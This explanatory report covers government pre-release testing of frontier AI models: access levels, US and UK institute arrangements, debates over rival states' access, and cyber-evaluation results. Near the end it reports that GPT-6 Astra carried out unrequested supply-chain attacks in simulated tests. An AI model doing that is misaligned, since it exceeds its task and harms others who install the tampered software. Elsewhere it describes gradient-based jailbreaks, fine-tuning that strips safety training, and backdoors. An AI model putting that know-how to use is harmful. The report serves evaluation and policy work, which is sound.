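# What a government evaluator learns from pre-release access to a frontier AI model

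## What pre-release testing is and what governments are given

In pre-release testing, evaluators from outside the company that built a frontier AI model examine it before customers or the public can use it. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The evaluator may be a company, a non-profit or a government body. Two government institutes do this work routinely: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both need the developers' consent because neither has the legal power to demand a model.

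Evaluators mainly want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm. They set it tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or planning steps towards a biological weapon, and record how far it gets. They also test its safeguards: the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the filters (classifiers) that screen its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of its use. Developers run such tests themselves, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for adding an outside check. Outsiders bring methods and expertise that can expose a company's blind spots, and governments, regulators and customers have more reason to trust results that don't come from the company selling the model.

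Testing before release also gives the developer time to postpone a launch or repair a filter, and gives a government time to prepare its own defences. For example, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could harden their systems against cyberattack before the model became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The public version of a model is poorly suited to evaluation because its guardrails can hide how much the underlying model can do, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for sound statistics. Developers therefore give evaluators more than customers get, but how much more varies considerably, and what an evaluator can learn varies with it.

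### Levels of access

Black-box access is permission to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, without seeing its internals. For example, a tester might ask the model to find the flaw in a program, read the answer, and repeat this a few hundred times to see how often the model succeeds. Charnock and colleagues describe black-box access as the common arrangement for outside evaluators.

Black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include under it access to checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and to a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also include the option to switch the filters off, and access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from customers or summarise. Evaluators receive all of this as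 ordinary text, so "black-box" describes how far they can see into the model, not how dangerous or revealing the text may be.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or a limited ability to change them. The evaluator may see logits, which are the scores a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), or log-probabilities, which are calculated from those scores. The ability to change the model usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses. For example, an evaluator might upload several hundred solved hacking exercises through the developer's interface, have the developer's machines train the model on them, and then measure whether the retrained model breaks into test systems more often than the original did. The weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, stay with the developer throughout.

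Weight-level access is the ability to read or hold those weights. With it, a tester can copy the weights onto its own computers, run the model without the developer's involvement, and record what happens inside each layer as the model answers. Anyone else who obtained the weights could also run the model.

Much of the literature loosely calls this last level white-box access. Charnock and colleagues use the term to mean full access to activations (the values a model computes internally as it handles an input), gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result) and the filters, along with freedom to set the objective in fine-tuning. A developer can offer much of this over a connection to its own servers, so that the tester sees internal values without ever having the model file. The term therefore covers both testers who can look inside the model and testers who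 have a copy of it. This difference has little effect on the quality of an evaluation but a very large effect on what could be leaked or stolen from the tester.

Authors also disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues (2024) counted it as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues draw on their definitions and repeat this one in the text, but their table puts fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box row and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the measure that training tries to reduce) in the white-box row. Both placements are defensible, because fine-tuning alters the weights, which prompting cannot do, but a tester who works through the developer's interface never sees what has changed. Since "grey-box access" may or may not include the ability to retrain the model, it is clearer to name fine-tuning access explicitly.

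### Information, time and place

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things: access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed. They based this taxonomy on public evaluation reports, existing standards, the research literature and conversations with experts. They classify information by four subjects and three depths of disclosure. The table below condenses their scheme. "Dual-use" describes material that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, a system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation, and a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

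| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sites left out; dual-use topics kept in | Share of dual-use data; estimate of how much got past the filters | Full composition; methods of curation and of making synthetic data; controlled queries of the dataset |
| Deployment settings | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings; sampling parameters | Design of the scaffold |
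| The developer's own tests | Assertions about results | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts of attack tests |
| Safeguards | List of measures and of known weaknesses | Filter thresholds, error rates and design | Direct access to the filters; refusal training data |

An evaluator can have much of this information without access to the model's internals, and some of it would interest a competitor as much as a week of queries would. Among the least revealing items in the table is OpenAI's attestation to the research organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The recipes for the training data are among the most revealing.

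Charnock and colleagues combined these pieces into three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a model whose capabilities change by a whole step or whose release depends on the test results. The group wanted to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, none of which it specifies in technical terms. The group matched these three phrases to its three levels based on its own interpretation.

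The Code is more definite about time, giving at least 20 business days (four working weeks) for most model evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one week. They add in a footnote that AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5.

A week is enough to run existing benchmarks and try known ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. They may then conclude that a model lacks an ability when the real problem is poor elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training used to bring out the most a model can do. Longer tests require more of the developer's staff and may delay the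 release, and the model may change so much during a four-week test that the version tested no longer matches the one on sale. An evaluator with only a week learns less about a model's dangers, but also less about how to use it well, which is knowledge another developer or state might want.

The place where the model runs matters at least as much, because it decides what can physically leave. There are three main possibilities.

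- On the developer's servers, the evaluator connects through an interface. Text leaves, along with whatever numbers the developer chooses to return, while the weights stay. The developer can log every query and close the account.
- On the developer's premises, the evaluator's staff come to the model. The company can control devices and documents, and Charnock and colleagues point to reading rooms, escorts and personnel screening in other industries. What leaves then is mostly what people remember or have permission to write down.
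- On government machines, the developer must either send the weights or reach some technical arrangement that keeps them unreadable. If it simply sends them, their safety depends on the government's security and on the honesty of its staff.

The level of access can vary independently of where the testing happens. A tester on the developer's premises may study activations and gradients but leave with only notes, while a tester who only sends prompts may send them to a copy of the weights on its own government's network. The second tester works with black-box access, even though its institution holds the whole model. Governments have a motive for the second arrangement that companies and non-profits lack, because some of their test questions are classified and typing one into a company's system discloses it to the company.

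### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 and criticized the use of national security as a pretext for regulation, but its main role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It inherited agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

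The announcement is the fullest public description of what the US government receives. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, counting those done both before and after release, and some were on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" provided models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and their regular channel for feedback is an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

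This is at least black-box access, as defined above, to models that customers never see. CAISI did not state whether it may fine-tune them, where they run during classified tests, or who holds the weights. Its mention of classified environments could equally mean a copy of the weights on a government network or a protected link to the developer's servers. CAISI has shown an interest in alternatives by joining the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 to develop evaluation methods that keep data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

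In the announcement, CAISI also listed its purposes, which include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". An evaluator of this kind is supposed to learn things of strategic value and pass them on to colleagues, because a government office is responsible for tests that bear on national security. More people than CAISI's own small staff may therefore learn something from a test.

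CAISI's position weakened during the rest of 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order from late September, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent head. It also reported, based on two former officials who spoke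 anonymously, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The end of publication means that much of what an institute learns about a model stays private for longer, even if it tests no more deeply than before. Transformer reported that CAISI was continuing its testing and research.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section, on access to models, gives security agencies the main role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier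 model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, in consultation with other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, but it gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access. Under its own terms, the order cannot be read to require a licence or permit for new models.

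Under the White House order, the access period is up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Press accounts often give it as up to 30 days before release, but the public may get the model later than the partners do. This affects the evaluator's head start, which is the time between when it learns something and when outsiders could learn it anyway. The government's head start over the trusted partners is at most a month, while its head start over everyone else also includes any time between the partners' access and general release.

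The length was negotiated. A May 2026 draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* also gives 90 days for the unsigned draft. The maximum in the signed order is close to the 20 business days that the EU Code sets as a minimum for evaluators.

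The White House order does not specify the kind of access, so a developer could comply by opening an account on its own servers or by sending the weights. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which show that the drafters had considered the risk of leaks. The order's stated purposes also include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

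The agencies would have had to turn those conditions into working rules, and whether they did is not public. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day, Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the administration had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a starting date. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability that were voluntary for the laboratories. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News.

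Critics have focused on the lack of outside checks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, that the term "covered frontier model" has no public definition, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. She proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the process independently. This would improve the tests, but it would also give another group of people knowledge of unreleased models.

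Sharing a model is voluntary under the order, but the government has other ways to hold up a release. In the same year, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI had tested a restricted Anthropic model days before it went offline and had little influence on the outcome.

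### AISI and the American request

The British government set up AISI in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. AISI tests models for their capabilities and risk of misuse, and is better funded than CAISI. Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is good evidence of AISI's skill but weaker evidence about CAISI, because CAISI can work in classified settings and by then could no longer publish.

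AISI, too, has close links with the rest of its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has served as AISI's interim director, according to Transformer.

In late 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and the British institute published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI thus gave a foreign government's testers access as well as their own government's. The two institutes also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing.

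Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier.

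Earlier that month, Anthropic had not provided AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1, on the ground that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

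According to Mint, the senior US official's reason was that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure that US systems were secure before American partners received them. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Either US testers finished with Astra before AISI began, or the policy had exceptions. No public source shows which is true.

The administration said it wanted the chance to fix flaws in American systems first, because a model with strong hacking skills can find them whoever is running it. This concern is narrower than the loss of a developer's secrets, and it would apply even to a perfectly trustworthy evaluator. No official quoted in these accounts accused AISI of leaking anything or of using its access for British advantage. The episode also shows that AISI's access had little formal protection. A request from Washington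 was enough to put that access in doubt, and no one has publicly mentioned a contract or law that the institute could have used to resist it.

The Trump administration soon reversed its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (relayed by Reuters in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph said that access had returned for unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that with someone else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate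 AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

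## Three views of what access gives away

The United States has withdrawn its request to keep new models from AISI, an ally's evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Evaluators from a rival state, meaning any state that competes with the developer's own, would meet stronger objections. One view is that testing transfers valuable knowledge, so a rival's evaluators should get little or no access. A second view is that testers learn little that the model's release won't soon reveal, that ordinary safeguards can protect the rest, and that shallow access makes tests miss dangers. A third view is that the risk depends on what the evaluators test and how they test it.

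### Giving a rival little or nothing

This view combines concerns that the officials, companies and researchers below raised about similar cases. None of them states it in full for a rival state's evaluators.

Outside evaluation requires access to "some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the tech/AI sector", according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026). They wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the security field. The risks they list include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, ways around its safeguards, access that persists when it shouldn't, and exploitation by state-sponsored actors. They report that developers restrict access because of such concerns.

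This is good evidence that the industry has these fears, but weaker evidence about how often they come true. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Hurel and colleagues also wanted to make access workable, so they might not accept the conclusion that a rival should get no access.

Even advocates of wider access accept that it could expose sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters would learn about harmful capabilities, weaknesses in the filters and ways around the safeguards. Evaluators who see log-probabilities may work out details of the model's architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

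American officials have gone further than the companies. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Its justification referred to technologies essential to national security, and a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit was also in dispute. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply in any other way.

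Lutnick's order treated any foreigner's use of a model as a security risk, whatever the person's employer or purpose. If a company's own foreign staff could not use a model, a rival government's testers would hardly have been allowed to. However, the order was not about evaluators, and Fable 5 had already been on general release for three days. The order shows what officials were prepared to restrict, but it is not evidence that any tester passed on a secret.

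Developers have also resisted close inspection for reasons unrelated to rival states. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that "There will always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes the claim and calls it unsubstantiated. RUSI reports that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that cites secrecy may therefore also want to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders usually can't tell how much each motive matters.

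The argument is stronger when the evaluator is a rival state. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that a state that leads in AI may refuse to cooperate even when both sides would gain, because the rival may gain more and close the gap. A government institute could pass what it learned to its own country's developers. CAISI counts understanding international AI competition among its purposes, and a rival's institute would probably have the same interest. A developer that was too cautious at first can grant access later, but it can't take back what an evaluator has already learned.

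According to Anthropic, whose account RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The case supports the fear that a state will use access to a model to carry out an attack. But it involved no evaluator. The group used a commercially available model with its own scaffold, so a ban on pre-release testing would not have stopped it.

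### Deep access with ordinary safeguards

The opposing view is partly about timing, though the papers below do not develop this argument for a rival state. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can measure what it does, collect its outputs and look for jailbreaks, so an evaluator who does this a month before release gains a month's lead. Early results may also be a poor guide to a model's practical value. RUSI notes that developers describe many of their evaluations as harmless stand-ins for the real task, and as sensitive to noise and to the scaffold.

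The timing argument depends on the model being released afterward. With a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, an evaluator could learn things that outsiders would not discover for a long time. The argument also depends on the evaluator seeing roughly what customers will see, which is not the case when the evaluator has access to a helpful-only model or a raw chain of thought.

The better-documented part of the view concerns test quality. Casper and colleagues begin by noting that governments increasingly rely on audits, such as the bias audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools. An audit can reassure people without finding much, and how much it finds depends on the auditor's access.

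They then show what black-box audits miss. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and may overlook a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). Testers can show that a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that there are no failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. And if a harmful request fails, a tester who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it.

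Deeper access reduces the guesswork in finding attacks. A program can calculate gradients for the input as well as for the weights, and use them to improve an attack step by step. This is easiest with images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text changes a whole token at a time, but researchers have worked around this, for example by using gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

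Testers can also directly alter the numerical values inside the model, and some failures are easier to find that way than through any prompt. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access compares the answers given to users who say they are liberal or conservative. One who can see the model's activations can also check whether they distinguish the two groups. If they don't, this is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either group than any number of good answers.

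Safety training may hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo its safety training. A tester who can fine-tune the model can therefore check which dangerous abilities an attacker could recover if the weights leaked or the developer sold fine-tuning as a service.

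The paper's last addition is "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, so having the developer's settings saves an auditor that time. The training data may show where a flaw came from, and the internal test results show what the company has not tested.

The argument is more convincing for attacks and fine-tuning than for the study of a model's internals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. Some effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model, so black-box testers can get part of the benefit of white-box access. A black-box tester who receives a helpful-only model with the filters off also no longer has to guess what stopped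 a request.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Its reasons are that queries are easy to repeat, the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Like Casper and colleagues, it accepts that deeper access can reveal more, but it disagrees with them about when the extra risk is worth taking.

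Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal measures to address that risk. The weights would stay with the developer. Auditors would connect through an interface or, for unrestricted access, work in a secure room on the developer's premises. In one version of the interface, they would write their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the developer to run on the real model and data. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, like those for financial auditors, would cover what the auditors learned.

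They argue that with these measures, auditors could pose about as much risk as the developer's own staff. Employees may pose a greater risk of passing tacit knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The comparison is plausible, but they offer no count of leaks by either group. They also say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem, and they doubt that companies could hold auditors to the rules as firmly as they hold employees without outside legal backing.

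Charnock and colleagues reached a similar judgement two years later. They consider a leak unlikely and conclude that the risks can "likely be mitigated" through measures such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester needs, and logs of every file opened. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for "deep, secure access" and point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. All of this is reasoning from practice in other industries. Stephen Casper co-wrote all three papers, so their judgements are not independent.

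#### When the evaluator works for a rival

Neither Casper and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues were writing about a rival state's evaluators, and only part of their argument applies to that case. Deep access would still improve a rival's tests, since a gradient-based attack exposes the same flaws whoever runs it. But the developer's own government, or a private auditor it trusts, could use the same methods and find most of the same dangers. Better detection is therefore a reason to give somebody deep access, but giving it to a rival requires a further reason, such as the rival's refusal to believe results it can't check.

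The claim about safeguards is weakened more when the tester works for a rival state. An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers protects them even from a dishonest tester, although a state can attack it with far more skill. Legal safeguards depend on the threat of being sued and losing future work, which may deter an auditor from breaking a confidentiality agreement. But a rival state's official may have to report home as part of the job. The comparison with employees fails for the same reason.

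The closest precedent in Casper and colleagues' paper is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear sites. It shows that states will admit inspectors from rival countries under some conditions. But those inspectors work for an international agency, while a rival's national institute would work for its own government. Brundage and colleagues would probably exclude such an institute, because they want private auditors who are free from commercial and political influence.

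### Judging by what evaluators test and how

Bucknall and colleagues write about rivals, starting with cases in which competing states shared technology because they could choose which part to share. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

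They ask four questions about any proposed cooperation on AI safety. Could it advance AI capabilities worldwide? Could it improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own? Could it expose other sensitive information, such as how a country protects its power grid? Could it give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system? They also rate four areas of work. "Verification" here means technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, "protocols" are agreed codes of practice, and "infrastructure" covers shared computers and software.

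| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

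Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but add that this is no reason to avoid the other two. They rate no area above "moderate" on any question, and their ratings are reasoned opinions that aren't based on measurements.

The reasons behind a model's evaluation scores are more useful to know than the scores themselves. A rival might catch up by learning elicitation methods, which are ways of getting better performance from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can expose specialist knowledge,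 which tests for false or biased answers don't require. Most of these risks depend on the subject being tested, so two rivals could work together on tests for bias and leave out weapons.

An evaluator can also expose its own government's secrets. If it brings test questions about weapons to another country's developer, the questions reveal something about what its government knows. A rival government may therefore hold back its best tests, which would lower the risk to its secrets but also make inviting it less useful.

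These ratings mostly concern joint work on methods, such as writing a benchmark together. Bucknall and colleagues say much less about giving a rival access to the model itself. They write that this could create greater opportunities for harm, but they think such harm is unlikely to go completely undetected. That may be true of tampering with a system, but an evaluator can learn and remember a useful technique without leaving a trace.

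*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access by which part of the model is on offer (such as its outputs, weights or training data), how someone may use it (such as by sampling, inspecting or fine-tuning), and which group receives it. For example, a developer could let a foreign institute sample outputs to check for biased answers while reserving fine-tuning for its own government. This division is more precise than a single scale from closed to open, on which each step appears to add a similar amount of risk.

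Kembery and colleagues warn that the categories can overlap, because someone with access to one part of a model may be able to deduce another. Their main complaint is that evidence on the risks and benefits of each kind of access is generally lacking. Earlier researchers had concentrated on what to release to the public and neglected governments and safety institutes. Kembery and colleagues want evaluators to repeat tests of harmful capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks under different kinds of access, then compare experts with novices. Too little access also has drawbacks, including delays to safety research while models are still relatively harmless.

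This third view fits the variety of real tests better than a general rule for or against access. It is compatible with supporting deep access in other settings, since Ben Bucknall also co-authored Casper and colleagues' paper. Its weakness is that somebody has to enforce the distinctions. A general-purpose model will answer questions on almost any subject, so permission to test it for bias limits an evaluator only if the developer blocks or monitors other uses. Until someone collects the evidence that Kembery and colleagues asked for, a developer and a government can reasonably disagree about the risk of a proposed test.

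### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on five factual questions, though people who agreed on every fact might still disagree about how much risk to accept for a better test.

- How long is the evaluator's head start? A month's notice of a model's abilities is worth much less if the public then gets the same model than if the developer keeps it to a few partners.
- Can a rival train its own model on the outputs of a test? The case for exclusion is stronger if a few thousand answers are enough to help, and weaker if a rival needs millions or can buy equally good ones after release.
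- Does knowledge of a model's weaknesses last? A jailbreak that the developer fixes before launch soon loses its value, while a method that works on one model after another could help an attacker for years. The same applies to methods of elicitation.
- What do outputs reveal about a model's design? If ordinary text discloses little, black-box access protects most of a developer's engineering secrets, but numbers such as log-probabilities may disclose more.
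- Can a developer confine access to what it meant to give? Casper and colleagues' case depends on interfaces, secure rooms and rules that hold, and in this setting they would have to hold against a state.

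## Capability levels and release timing

An evaluator that saves no outputs and learns nothing about a model's design still has the test scores. From these, it can tell what the model can do, how reliably, roughly how much computation it needs to do it, and how far it surpasses earlier models. The evaluator also knows that a launch is probably near. It doesn't learn which data and training methods produced the model's abilities, which ones failed, or how much computing power the training took.

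### AISI's results on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In cyber ranges, a model attacks a whole simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

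The British government therefore learned that someone who already had a foothold in a small, poorly defended company network could direct this model to take over the rest. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview also failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

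Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model has the ability, but they are a poor measure of its reliability, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI tested a newer version of the model in May, and it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had passed that test before, as The Decoder also noted.

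AISI also learned that a bigger budget could improve an attacker's results, because the model was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. For models already on sale, testers can easily convert a token count into money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro (the last two are Chinese models). For an unreleased model, a tester can count the tokens but may not know the price until the developer sets one.

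AISI did not say when it received Mythos Preview, so the length of its head start is unknown. Its head start on the scores had ended by 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. The scores were already public when Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* covered them that day. The public still could not use the model at that point.

A rival's engineers could have learned very little from these numbers about how to build such a model. AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through a range, its progress curve doesn't even show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. Mythos Preview improved more on long attacks than on single challenges, so a rival might infer that Anthropic had worked on long tasks, but most developers would already have thought of doing that.

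### AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra

Anyone who followed the news had 27 days' warning before release that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" such capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did reach the Critical level, and released it two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that this level means the model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and devise its own attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

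AISI's best-known finding about Astra, reported on 28 September, was that it carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, which spreads the damage to them. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the rate at 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

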